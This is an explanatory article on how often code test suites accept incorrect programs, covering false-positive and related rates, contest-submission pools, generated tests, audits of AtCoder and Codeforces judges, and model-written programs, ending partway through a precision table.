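# Measuring how often code test suites accept incorrect programs

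## What the false-positive rate of a test suite measures

A test suite is a set of checks that a computer runs on a program to accept or reject it. Programmers use suites to catch mistakes in their own code. Researchers also use them to grade programs written by language models and to train those models. A suite makes an error when it rejects a correct program or accepts an incorrect one. The second kind of error is called a false positive, and a suite's false-positive rate is the share of incorrect programs that it accepts.

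### Passing the tests and being correct

A task describes in words what a program should do. A test, in the simplest case, is an input and the output that a correct program should give. The computer runs the program on each input and compares its output with the expected one. The suite accepts the program if every test passes and rejects it otherwise, and this result is called the verdict.

Task 44 of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises with an average of 7.7 tests each, asks for a function that converts a number to another base. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) print the answer given by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The function repeatedly divides the number by the base while the number is above zero, and puts each remainder at the front of a string. It correctly returns "22" for 8 in base 3.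 For 0, the loop never starts, so the function returns an empty string instead of "0". None of the task's tests uses 0 as the number to convert, so the program passes. Wang and colleagues read through programs written by six models and found that the tests had accepted 19 of the 557 they judged incorrect, or about 3.4%. The real share may well be higher, because readers overlook bugs too.

A correct program must work on every input the task allows, but a test suite checks only a handful of them. A formal proof could cover the rest, but Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, explain that proving programs correct was already hard in narrow domains, let alone for arbitrary problems, so benchmarks relied on tests. In another of their HumanEval examples, ChatGPT had to return the sorted common elements of two lists. Its function sorts the elements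 correctly but then converts the result to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The function still passes the benchmark's tests because the elements happen to come out in order on those inputs.

Checking that the tests exercise all of the code doesn't help much. A test with any positive number runs every line of the faulty base converter. In *Who Judges the Judge*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in a large study of online judges, the websites that run contestants' programs against hidden tests. Of the accepted but wrong solutions they uncovered, 88.2% had passed suites that executed every line.

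False positives matter because they inflate benchmark scores and, in training, can change what a model writes. A benchmark turns a test suite's verdicts into a score, usually pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k programs passes. Weak tests inflate this score by different amounts for different models. When Liu and colleagues added many more tests to HumanEval, two open models that had ranked no higher than ChatGPT moved above it. In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes the reward. The model writes several programs for the same task. In *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), each program earns 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and the training step then makes the better-than-average programs in the group more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that this procedure amplifies whatever the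 checker accepts, including false positives.

### The four outcomes and their rates

Identifying a suite's mistakes requires a separate way to tell whether a program is correct. This ground truth can be an official contest verdict, a stronger suite, the developers' own fix or a human reader's judgment. Comparing the suite's verdict with the ground truth gives four possible outcomes.

| | Program is correct | Program is incorrect |
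|---|---|---|
| **Suite accepts** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Suite rejects** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from the counts in these cells:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{incorrect})$$

$$\text{true-positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct})$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accept})$$

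$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{FP}{TP+FP} = P(\text{incorrect} \mid \text{accept})$$

The false-positive rate is calculated from the right-hand column, which contains the incorrect programs. To estimate it, a researcher needs a set of programs already known to be wrong, called a known-incorrect pool, and measures the fraction that the test suite accepts. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is calculated from the left-hand column and needs programs known to be right. Precision and the false discovery rate are both calculated from the top row, which contains the accepted programs. Precision is the fraction of those programs that are correct and the false discovery rate is the fraction that are incorrect, so the two add up to 1.

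Many papers report the true-negative rate, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. *AetherCode* (2025), a contest benchmark, treats each suite as a classifier of programs, using the true-positive rate to measure whether the tests are correct and the true-negative rate to measure how much they cover. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, call these rates "fidelity" and "kill rate". They caution that a contest platform's "accepted" verdict doesn't prove a program is correct, so fidelity only measures agreement with that platform. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) takes a false-positive rate of zero to mean only that the suite accepted none of the incorrect programs tried, and marks the false-negative rate as not applicable when a collection contains no correct programs.

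### How the mix of programs changes the answer

A test suite's false-positive rate is the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. The share of accepted programs that are incorrect also depends on the mix of programs tested, so a 5% false-positive rate doesn't generally mean that 5% of accepted programs are wrong. Suppose a suite accepts 5% of incorrect programs and 95% of correct ones, and is run on 1,000 programs. If 500 are incorrect, it accepts 25 incorrect programs and 475 correct ones, so 5% of the accepted programs are incorrect. If 900 are incorrect, it accepts 45 incorrect programs and 95 correct ones, so about 32% of the accepted programs are incorrect.

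| Correct programs among the 1,000 | Correct and accepted | Incorrect and accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |

With 500 correct programs the two figures agree. With 100, the suite passes 95 correct programs and also 45 of the 900 incorrect ones, so 45 of the 140 accepted programs are wrong. The suite has not changed at all. If we write *f* for the false-positive rate, *t* for the true-positive rate and π for the share of all programs that are correct, then

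$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi)+t\,\pi}$$

A strong model can also make a poor suite look good, because it writes few incorrect programs for the suite to accept. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 programs are correct, and a much worse suite accepts 855 of them along with 45 of the 100 incorrect ones. Again, 5% of the accepted programs are wrong (45 of 900), but this suite accepts 45% of the incorrect programs.

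He and colleagues report figures that look very much like this effect. They took tests from CodeContests, a public collection of contest problems, along with tests built by the same method, and ran them on programs from three models. On the hardest problems, precision was 10.8% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 24.1% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 57.7% for GPT-4o. The weakest model solves the fewest hard problems, so wrong programs make up most of those the tests accept. This mix of right and wrong programs probably doesn't explain the whole difference. He and colleagues also suspect that less skilled programmers write more code that gives right answers too slowly, a fault that small tests don't reveal. That would raise the false-positive rate itself, and precision alone cannot distinguish this from the effect of the mix.

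### Why the true-positive rate belongs beside it

A test suite can trivially reach a false-positive rate of zero by rejecting every program. If the base-conversion task included a test that expected an unrelated word as the answer, every incorrect program would fail, but so would every correct one. Liang and colleagues make this point about their kill rate, which they call meaningless without fidelity.

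Some real test suites reject most programs, correct or not. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found more than 4,000 CodeContests problems whose tests rejected at least 90% of the incorrect submissions and at least 90% of the correct ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gives two reasons why tests reject correct programs. Some problems have several right answers but their tests accept only one, and some automatically altered inputs break the problem's own rules, so correct programs produce different outputs for them. Of the 122 problems checked there, 35 had solutions that were listed as correct but failed the tests. Outside program testing, Ray found an extreme case in which a standard validator for JSON, a data format, had a false-positive rate of zero on 80 incorrect replies only because it could not parse any of them.

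One way to combine the two rates is to subtract them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use Youden's index, an old statistic for diagnostic tests:

$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

With a 0-or-1 reward, a correct program's average reward is the true-positive rate and an incorrect program's is the false-positive rate, so *J* is how much more reward a correct program receives on average. A perfect suite has *J* = 1. A suite that accepts everything or rejects everything has *J* = 0, and its rewards give the policy no information about correctness. If *J* is negative, incorrect programs receive more reward on average than correct ones. The suite in the table above has *J* = 0.90.

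*J* is a useful summary, but it does not show the balance between the two errors. A suite that accepts every correct program and 10% of the incorrect ones also scores 0.90. Of the same 1,000 programs, 100 of which are correct, it accepts 100 correct programs and 90 incorrect ones, so 47% of the programs it accepts are incorrect, compared with 32% for the other suite. Reporting both rates is better.

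A low true-positive rate can mean either that the tests are faulty or that the original judge accepted incorrect programs. *AetherCode* treats it as a sign of faulty tests. *CodeHacker* (2026), which generates tests meant to break contest solutions, instead holds that if a new test rejects programs the original judge had accepted, those programs were false positives in the old labels. To find out which explanation is true of a given program, someone has to look at the input that caused the failure and work out the right answer.

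### Conflicting uses of "false positive"

The terminology is inconsistent in two ways. The first is what counts as a "positive". People who train or grade models look for correct programs, so they call a passing program a positive, while software testers look for bugs, so many of them call a failing test a positive. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025), a collection of inputs that break accepted contest programs, follows the testers' usage and calls an accepted buggy program a "false negative" because the tests missed the bug. It even applies that label to the solutions from *Who Judges the Judge*, which had itself called them false positives.

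*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) defines a false positive as a test failure that does not point to a real bug. *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a similar convention for tests written to expose a known bug, where a test that fails for an unrelated reason is a false positive and one that reveals no bug is a false negative. Both conventions are valid, but a reader who moves between the two literatures can confuse false positives with false negatives.

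A reported "false positive rate" can also have the wrong denominator. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, report one for several datasets. They took 50 problems that their model had solved according to the tests and read one solution for each. Every program they read had already passed, so the figure is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is a false discovery rate. Converting it to a false-positive rate requires knowing how many of the model's programs were correct and how many of the correct ones passed.

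*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) defines "leakiness" as the fraction of a task's passing programs that fail a second, larger suite. It is undefined for a task on which no program passes. In theoretical work on noisy rewards, by contrast, ρ⁺ (Gupta and Joshi) and δ_FP (Rad and colleagues) denote the probability that an incorrect program earns the reward. It is therefore safer to check the denominator of each measure than to rely on its name.

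### Wrong programs and slow programs

In a programming contest, a program must give the right output within a time limit, so it can fail even if all its answers are correct. He et al. give the example of adding up the distances from every point in a tree, a branching network of points, to its root. The naive method walks the whole path for each point. On random trees the paths are short, so the method runs fast enough. On a tree that is one long chain, the work grows with the square of the number of points, and the program runs out of time. A test suite without such a chain will accept the program.

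Under contest rules, a program that gives correct answers but runs too slowly is a false positive if the tests accept it. Li and colleagues counted such programs separately as "slow positives". In CodeContests, they estimated that 4% of accepted solutions were wrong and 46% were wrong or slow. (*HARDTESTGEN* later quotes the 46% as if it covered slow programs only.) Most HumanEval tasks set no time limit, so the distinction does not apply to them.

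Whether slow programs count as incorrect also affects comparisons between human and model code. He et al. found that 14.9% of incorrect human programs failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 30.0% of incorrect programs from their three models. Suppose a suite has only small inputs and accepts every slow program and 5% of those with wrong output. It would accept about 192 of 1,000 incorrect human programs (19%) and 335 of 1,000 incorrect model programs (about 34%). If slow programs were excluded, the false-positive rate would be 5% for both groups. The suite's acceptance rates are hypothetical, but the example shows that a suite can appear worse at judging model code only because more of the incorrect model programs are slow.

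Slow programs also make up a substantial share of what contest tests miss in practice. On the contest site Codeforces, participants can "hack" a rival's accepted program by submitting an input that breaks it. Of the roughly one million attempts that Hort and Moonen collected, 31.4% made the program give a wrong answer and 9.1% made it exceed its time limit.

### Counting programs and counting tasks

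All the rates so far are fractions of programs. Another useful rate is the fraction of tasks on which the tests accept at least one wrong program. The two rates can differ widely. *Who Judges the Judge* covers 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems and reports 3,440 bugs among them. If each bug belongs to a different solution, about 0.6% of the accepted solutions were wrong. But 43.4% of the problems had at least one wrong solution that was accepted.

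This is partly because problems had 577 accepted solutions on average, and among that many even a rare error turns up somewhere. If the wrong solutions had been scattered at random over equally popular problems, about 97% of the problems would have had at least one. The actual figure of 43.4% suggests that wrong solutions are concentrated in problems whose suites miss a mistake many contestants make, while other suites have no gaps that anyone found. Differences in popularity between problems must also explain some of the gap between the two percentages.

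A per-task figure therefore depends on how many programs a study examined for each task. If the study had drawn only one accepted solution per problem, it would have found a wrong one for only a small fraction of the 939 problems. Similarly, the number of hackable tasks, meaning those whose tests accept at least one wrong program that an attacker has found, depends on the attacker's effort, since a more persistent attacker may find more of them in the same suites.

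## Using rejected contest submissions

Measuring a test suite's false-positive rate requires programs already known to be wrong, and programming contests produce huge numbers of them. Contest sites keep each submission along with its verdict from the official tests. The CodeContests dataset alone contains tens of millions of submissions labelled correct or incorrect. Researchers with other tests for the same problems can run the incorrect submissions on those tests and count how many pass.

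### Turning verdicts into rates

The official verdict serves as the ground truth, and the procedure is short:

1. Collect the submissions to each problem, together with their official verdicts.
2. Draw the same number of accepted and rejected submissions for each problem.
3. Run all of them on the suite under test.
4. Divide the number of rejected submissions that the suite accepts by the number of rejected submissions run. This is the false-positive rate. The same fraction for the accepted submissions is the true-positive rate.

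For *CodeContests+*, Wang and colleagues drew up to 100 accepted and 100 rejected submissions per problem and kept the problems with at least ten of each. This left 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems. Running each submission on roughly 200 tests took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. Another team, He and colleagues, also tried their tests on both human submissions and programs written by models.

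The cap of 100 stops a few popular problems from dominating the results. Drawing equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs doesn't distort either rate, because each is calculated within one group. It does make precision meaningless outside the sample, because precision depends on the share of correct programs, which the researchers set at half.

How badly the rejected submissions fail also matters, because a program that fails a single official test is much harder for a suite to catch than one that fails nearly all of them. A random draw contains whatever mix the contestants produced. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of AI agents that judge programs, controls the mix in its USACO-Judge benchmark by spreading the rejected submissions over five bands of official score, from programs that fail most tests to near misses. The easy problems had too few near misses to fill the top band,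 so the benchmark takes extra submissions from the band below. The same suite will probably show a higher false-positive rate on a pool like this than on a random draw, so two sound studies of it could report different figures.

### How datasets replace the official tests

Researchers write new tests because they usually can't get the official ones. Most contest sites publish their problems but not their tests, as Wang and colleagues explain, although a few contests, such as the USA Computing Olympiad, release both. For some benchmarks, researchers instead submit programs to Codeforces and use its verdicts. But the site forbids crawlers on its judging pages and limits how often anyone can submit, according to *AetherCode*.

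Experts can write substitutes by hand, but this costs too much for thousands of problems. CodeContests used mutation, which makes new inputs by altering existing ones. TACO, another large collection, had a language model write the inputs directly. But a model can't write out a graph with a million points, so tests made this way are too small to catch programs that are correct but too slow.

In *CodeContests+*, one language model agent wrote a program that generates inputs, plus about 20 commands that run it with different sizes and special cases. A second agent wrote a validator, a program that reads an input and reports any rule of the problem that the input breaks. The first agent received the inputs that failed, along with the reasons, and revised its generator until the inputs passed. A known correct solution then produced the expected outputs.

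About a quarter of Codeforces problems have more than one right answer, so comparing a program's output with a stored answer isn't enough. For these problems, a third agent wrote a checker, a program that works out whether an answer is valid.

### Illegal inputs

An input is legal if it meets the limits and guarantees in the problem statement. Suppose a problem requires putting tasks in order so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and guarantees that no tasks depend on each other in a circle. Mutation can easily produce an input with such a circle, which has no right answer. A correct program may then print nonsense or crash, and the stored "expected" output is also nonsense because it came from another correct program run on the same input.

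Wang and colleagues ran their validators on all 1.18 million generated tests in the older CodeContests, and only 67.1% passed. This figure depends on the validators, which can be wrong. The researchers could automatically check for validators that reject legal inputs, but not for validators that overlook a rule.

A single test with an illegal input can make every correct program fail. More than 4,000 CodeContests suites reject at least 90% of both correct and incorrect submissions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to illegal inputs and to the lack of checkers for problems with several right answers.

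The low false-positive rates of these suites are weak evidence that they catch bugs. When a wrong program fails on an illegal input, its bug did not cause the failure, and the suite may contain no legal test that exposes the bug. Deleting the illegal tests may therefore raise the suite's false-positive rate.

The largest version of the new tests averages 98 per problem, slightly fewer than the older collection's 101, yet nearly twice as many problems had suites that scored well on both rates. A version with only 25 tests per problem still had over 80% more such problems than the older collection. Making more tests with the same generators helped further, but the quality of the tests mattered more than their number.

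Human problem setters also write faulty tests. Wang and colleagues mention that a problem in the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading university competition, turned out to have an incorrect test case.

### What adding tests does to both rates

For the Meta study *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models to write faster programs, but first needed tests that would reliably reject incorrect ones. They re-ran the Python submissions to CodeContests problems on the existing tests and removed any that failed from the correct group. This left 3,928 problems, with 938,227 correct programs and about 1.49 million incorrect ones.

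For each problem, a language model then made ten attempts at writing an input generator, and each generator supplied 15 inputs. The model never wrote the expected outputs. The researchers kept a set of 15 inputs only if at least two of the correct human programs gave identical outputs on all of them.

They measured the effect on a random sample of 300 problems, of which 257 received new tests:

| | Original tests | With the new tests added |
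|---|---|---|
| Mean false-positive rate | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Median false-positive rate | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| Problems with a rate above 5% | 81 | 27 |
| Problems with a rate above 20% | 43 | 8 |
| Mean true-positive rate | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The gap between the mean and the median shows that false acceptances are concentrated in a minority of problems. For one of these problems, the original tests accepted 71% of 7,627 incorrect submissions, and the new tests accepted 20%. For another, the rate fell from 100% to zero, and the mean gives this problem the same weight as the first even though it had only one incorrect submission.

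Adding a test can only make a suite reject more programs, so a lower false-positive rate is weak evidence that the suite has improved. The last row of the table shows that Youden's index *J*, which combines the two rates, fell on average from 0.917 to 0.879. If the labels are right, the added tests made the suites worse overall by this measure.

The comparison slightly favors the original tests. Chambon and colleagues had already removed every "correct" program that failed those tests, so the original true-positive rate had to be close to 100%. When a new test rejects one of the remaining programs, the test may be illegal or too demanding, the program may be wrong, or the problem may have several right answers.

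The researchers looked closely at some problems in a smaller sample of 50 and found clear cases of bad tests and bad labels. In one problem, the new tests caught 26 incorrect submissions that the original tests had accepted, and also rejected three submissions labeled correct that turned out to have bugs. In another, the generated inputs were so large that only 2 of 17 correct programs passed. In a third, an input broke the problem's rules and more than half of the correct programs failed.

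They therefore removed new tests, up to a limit for each problem, if more than 20% of the correct programs ran out of time on them or more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong answer. They then dropped any problem where the remaining tests rejected over a quarter of the correct programs or accepted more than 5% of the incorrect ones. This stage left 3,061 problems.

Chambon and colleagues also deleted individual "incorrect" programs that passed the improved suite, since these were no longer reliable examples of wrong code. They applied the 5% limit to the original pool, before those deletions, which is worth copying. If the limit were applied after the deletions, any suite could reach a false-positive rate of zero, because every program it accepted would be gone.

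The 2.11% figure predates the filtering. Removing tests can make a suite accept some incorrect programs it had rejected, while dropping the worst problems lowers the average without improving any suite. The figure also leaves out problems for which the model failed to produce usable tests, and these may be worse than the rest. The sample of 50 included ten such problems, and in four of them the original tests accepted between 11.5% and 61% of the incorrect submissions.

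### Demanding a perfect score

*AetherCode* sets a stricter standard. Its final test suites accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one in a collection of more than 30,000 human solutions to 456 problems from school olympiads and university contests. Each problem has at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect solutions. *AetherCode* first generated tests using the method of *CodeContests+*, with people checking the validators. Then 67 experienced contestants wrote more tests designed to make the incorrect solutions fail.

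The suites could still accept other wrong programs, even with a false-positive rate of zero on this collection. The contestants wrote tests against these same solutions, so measuring how well the suites work in general would require a fresh set of wrong programs. Twenty incorrect programs is also a small sample, since a suite that accepts 5% of wrong programs would still reject all 20 in a random sample about 36% of the time. *AetherCode* acknowledges that a perfect score may not be enough for problems with fewer than 50 incorrect solutions. Reviewers with at least three ICPC gold medals each therefore checked the tests for all the problems by hand.

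Requiring the suites to accept every correct solution also depends on the labels being right. If a solution labelled correct has a hidden bug, a suite can meet this requirement only by leaving out every test that would expose the bug.

### How to show that an accepted submission is wrong

In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They took 106 medium-difficulty problems and up to the first 200 accepted C++ submissions to each, 20,375 in total. Five coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) then tried to write tests that would catch errors the official tests had missed. For each problem, the agents had access to the problem statement and one accepted solution, but not to the official tests or the submissions being checked.

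In a simple example of a test suite accepting an incorrect program, a task gives three whole numbers from 1 to 10 and asks whether they are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. One program adds them up and answers "yes" if the total is 17. It gives the right answer for 5 5 7, 7 5 5, 5 7 7 and 5 6 7, so a suite with only these four tests accepts it. It wrongly answers "yes" for 5 4 8, which also adds up to 17.

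To confirm that a submission like this is wrong without relying on the official verdict, Xie and colleagues used a series of checks:

1. **Agreement.** They ran eight accepted solutions on the input and took the majority's output as the expected one. If the submission printed something else, or crashed, it became a candidate. On 5 4 8, the other programs would answer "no".
2. **Repetition.** They ran the submission again on a fixed machine and kept it only if it failed consistently.
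3. **A larger vote.** They compared the expected output with the outputs of 80 accepted submissions to the same problem. If most of these agreed with the suspect program, the eight solutions were probably the ones at fault. Brute-force programs settled disputes. These try every possibility, which makes them slow but easy to get right.
4. **Legality.** A validator had to accept the input. A language model wrote it from the problem statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would later judge. Each validator first had to accept all the official inputs and reject an empty one.
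5. **Rounding.** They discarded cases where the outputs differed only by a tiny rounding error.

The main count comes from one agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. Its tests rejected 746 submissions that seemed to have passed the official tests. Ten of these had run out of time on the official tests, and seven did not fail consistently. The larger vote removed 125 more, and the rounding check removed 15. That left 589 submissions, or 2.9% of the 20,375, across 74 of the 106 problems.

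The larger vote mattered mainly because of one problem, which accounted for 123 of the 125 reversals. The original eight solutions were all wrong on that problem, so an audit using only their votes would have marked 123 submissions as incorrect based on a faulty expected output.

The other four agents found between 514 and 597 wrong submissions each, and the five together found 906, or 4.4% of the total. The legality check removed another 1,094 candidates because every input that made them fail was illegal. None of these came from Codex, so the need for the check depends a lot on which agent writes the tests. Some of the 1,094 may still be wrong, since nobody looked for legal inputs that break them, so 906 is a minimum.

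These findings look solid. For the 589 submissions, Xie and colleagues had a model write new solutions to the problems without seeing the expected outputs, and found no errors in those outputs. On one problem, the new solution was based on the same misreading of the statement as the wrong submissions, and a brute-force program was needed to determine which outputs were correct. One of the researchers also reviewed a sample of 203 of the 906 and overturned none. Another model wrote 416 deliberately illegal inputs to test some of the validators, which rejected every input.

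The method depends on most contestants being right, so a mistake that nearly everyone makes would become the expected answer. It also can't handle problems with several right answers, so Xie and colleagues left those problems out. The first 200 submissions to each problem make up only 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions, so the researchers do not offer 2.9% or 4.4% as a rate for the whole site.

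Both percentages are false discovery rates, because they are shares of accepted programs. To get the official tests' false-positive rate, we also need to know how many submissions they reject. If a share *d* of the accepted submissions is wrong, there are *r* rejected submissions for every accepted one, and all the rejected ones really are wrong, then

$$\text{false-positive rate of the official tests} = \frac{d}{d+r}$$

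With *d* = 4.4%, the rate is about 4.2% if there is one rejection for every acceptance, and about 1.4% if there are three. These values of *r* are only examples, because we can't determine the real ratio from a sample with a fixed number of submissions from each group.

### Earlier audits and Codeforces hacks

*Who Judges the Judge* had earlier estimated that about 0.6% of AtCoder's accepted submissions were wrong, far below the 2.9% that Codex alone found. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. The earlier audit used randomly generated inputs and a majority vote, while the agents could write inputs aimed at specific mistakes. When Xie and colleagues compared the two approaches on submissions that AtCoder had rejected, random inputs caught 82.7% and the agents' inputs caught 91.9% to 93.2%. But the two audits also covered different problems and submissions, so the tests can't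 explain the whole difference.

Some of the same researchers then published the wrong programs as a dataset, *TrickyBugs* (2024). It contains 3,043 buggy programs, found among about 400,000 submissions, that passed the existing tests for 324 contest tasks. Such a dataset is useful because a pool of rejected submissions lacks these programs.

Hacks on Codeforces, in which contestants submit inputs meant to break other people's programs, are another source. A contestant gains points for a successful hack and loses points for a failed one. The site first checks that the input is legal, and Hort and Moonen found that 15.4% of attempts failed this check. People therefore produce illegal inputs too, though less often than mutation programs do. In the AtCoder study, Xie and colleagues found an even lower rate for AI agents, with at most 3.8% of any agent's inputs being illegal.

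Hort and Moonen collected 393,382 successful hacks but had to leave out 104,765 because Codeforces shortens long inputs when it shares them. This probably removed many of the hacks that make programs run out of time, since those tend to need very long inputs. The remaining 288,617 cover 5,578 problems. The researchers could find the source code of only 2,196 hacked programs, so *Codehacks* is much more useful as a collection of tests than as a pool of wrong programs. It also covers problems unevenly, since a problem with weak official tests attracts many easy hacks and one that nobody managed to hack doesn't appear at all.

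### The wrong programs that are missing from the pool

A pool of rejected submissions contains only programs that failed the official tests. If we run those tests on the pool again, their false-positive rate will be close to zero, no matter how many incorrect programs they accepted during the contest.

The AtCoder study is mostly consistent with this, although it reports that the official tests caught only 93.6% of 26,682 rejected submissions. Of the 1,696 programs counted as missed, 1,542 ran out of time, which Xie and colleagues did not count as a bug for any suite. Only 154, or about 0.6% of the pool, passed. The researchers gave programs an extra half-second and removed the default limit on stack memory, so a few verdicts should differ from the originals.

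The measured false-positive rate depends heavily on which faulty submissions are in the pool. *Beyond the Verdict* uses UOJ-Bench, a collection of faulty submissions to the Universal Online Judge. The standard tests had caught 479 of these submissions. Another 1,046 had passed those tests, but members of the site's community later hacked them. The standard tests therefore have a false-positive rate of 0% on the first group, 100% on the second and 69% on both together. All three figures are correct, but none of them measures how often the tests accept a wrong program in practice.

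The missing programs also distort comparisons with other suites. Suppose contestants write 1,050 wrong programs, and the official tests reject 1,000 of them and accept 50. A new suite accepts 20 of the 1,000 and 30 of the 50. Both suites therefore accept 50 of the 1,050 wrong programs, a false-positive rate of 4.8%. But when measured only on the rejected submissions, the rate is 0% for the official tests and 2% for the new suite.

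If *m* is the share of all wrong programs that the official tests miss, the new suite's real false-positive rate is

$$f = (1-m)\,f_{\text{rejected}} + m\,f_{\text{missed}}$$

where $f_{\text{rejected}}$ is its rate on the wrong programs that the official tests caught, and $f_{\text{missed}}$ its rate on those they missed. A pool of rejected submissions measures only the first of these. The second is likely to be higher, because a bug that escaped the official tests is usually hard to trigger.

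This matters more for suites that accept fewer rejected submissions, because the possible error is larger relative to the measured rate. If *m* is 4.8%, as in the example, a suite that accepts 8.27% of rejected submissions, the average for the original tests in the Meta study, would have a real false-positive rate between about 8% and 13%. For a suite that accepts 2.11%, the range is about 2% to 7%, so the real rate could be more than three times the measured one.

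Wrong programs among the accepted submissions also distort the true-positive rate. If 4.4% of the accepted submissions are wrong, a perfect suite would reject them and score only 95.6%, while a worse suite that misses the same bugs as the official tests could score 100%. Xie and colleagues point to CodeContests-O, a dataset whose builders revise their tests until the tests agree with the official verdicts. When a test exposes a bug in an accepted program, the builders treat the test as wrong and change it.

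The obvious remedy is to add wrong programs that the official tests accepted, taken from hacks or audits like the one on AtCoder. It is best to report their results separately, because combining them with the results for rejected submissions requires an estimate of *m*. The pool will still be incomplete, because one search can miss many wrong programs. Among the five agents, Codex, which produced the main count, failed to find 317 of the 906 wrong submissions.

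## Sampling wrong programs from models

Rejected contest submissions contain the mistakes that people make. A test suite used to grade or train a language model has to catch the model's mistakes, which may be different. The direct way to collect these mistakes is to have models attempt the tasks and keep the incorrect programs. This also works for tasks that never appeared in a contest, as long as the incorrect programs can be identified without relying on the suite.

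### Collecting and labelling the programs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the tasks and one or more models.
2. Ask each model for several programs per task. Models pick their words partly at random, so repeated requests produce different programs.
3. Label every program with a judge that is independent of the suite, such as a contest site, the official tests or a human reader.
4. Measure the suite's false-positive rate on the wrong programs.

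The third step is the hardest. Contest sites give authoritative verdicts, but they limit how often people can submit. Official tests can be run locally without those limits, though *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that AtCoder stopped publishing them for new contests in December 2024. A person can judge programs by reading them, without a contest site or official tests, but can only get through a small number. Whichever method researchers choose, the wrong programs it misses will be absent from the pool, as they are from a pool of rejected human submissions.

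Programs that don't compile are best counted separately, because any suite rejects them, whatever its tests, and including them lowers its measured false-positive rate. *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) submitted one program by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for each of 80 contest problems. The contest sites accepted 5, found wrong answers in 63, stopped 5 for running too long and could not compile 7. If a suite accepted 6 of the 68 wrong programs that compiled, its false-positive rate would be 8.8% without the seven that didn't and 8.0% with them.

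### AlphaCode's hand-checked solutions

Li and colleagues made an early attempt at this in 2022 while building AlphaCode. They sampled programs from a billion-parameter model, then read one passing program for each of 50 solved problems per dataset. APPS, in the first row, is an older collection of programming problems.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
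|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, before added tests and filtering | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, as released | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

These are false discovery rates, meaning the share of accepted programs that are wrong. They can be much higher than false-positive rates, the share of wrong programs that are accepted. On HumanEval, 30% of the accepted programs were wrong here, while *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* used human readers to identify wrong programs and found that the tests accepted only 3.4% of them.

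Li and colleagues remark that the figure also tends to be lower with fewer samples and simpler problems, both of which applied to APPS and HumanEval. Suppose the model can't solve a problem, but one in 10,000 of its programs passes the tests anyway. With 200 samples, the problem has a 2% chance of counting as solved. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 samples and practically 100% with a million. Drawing more programs therefore tends to put more of these falsely solved problems among the 50.

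The drop from 62% to 4% had two causes. Li and colleagues altered existing inputs to make up to 200 new tests per problem, keeping an input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output. They also removed problems that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The team published its labels for APPS and HumanEval in *AlphaCode data materials* (2022), where other researchers can check them.

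### Three models and human contestants on the same tests

He and colleagues used the procedure on a larger scale to evaluate HardTests, their collection of 26,600 problems with generated tests. They chose 1,253 problems, 600 from Codeforces and 653 from AtCoder. For each problem, they sampled ten programs each from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and GPT-4o, which gave 37,590 programs. They ran the AtCoder programs on official tests and submitted the others to Codeforces. For comparison, they took ten human submissions to each of 800 Codeforces problems, along with the official verdicts.

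The table gives the precision of the TACO tests and of HardTests, which is the share of accepted programs that were correct. The difficulty levels come from Luogu, a Chinese contest site.

| Difficulty | 7B model: TACO | 7B model: HardTests | GPT-4o: TACO | GPT-4o: HardTests | Humans: TACO | Humans: HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96.4% | 95.2% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 93.3% |
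| 2 | 76.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 91.5% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 70.8% | 90.9% | 94.1% | 75.9% | 73.7% |
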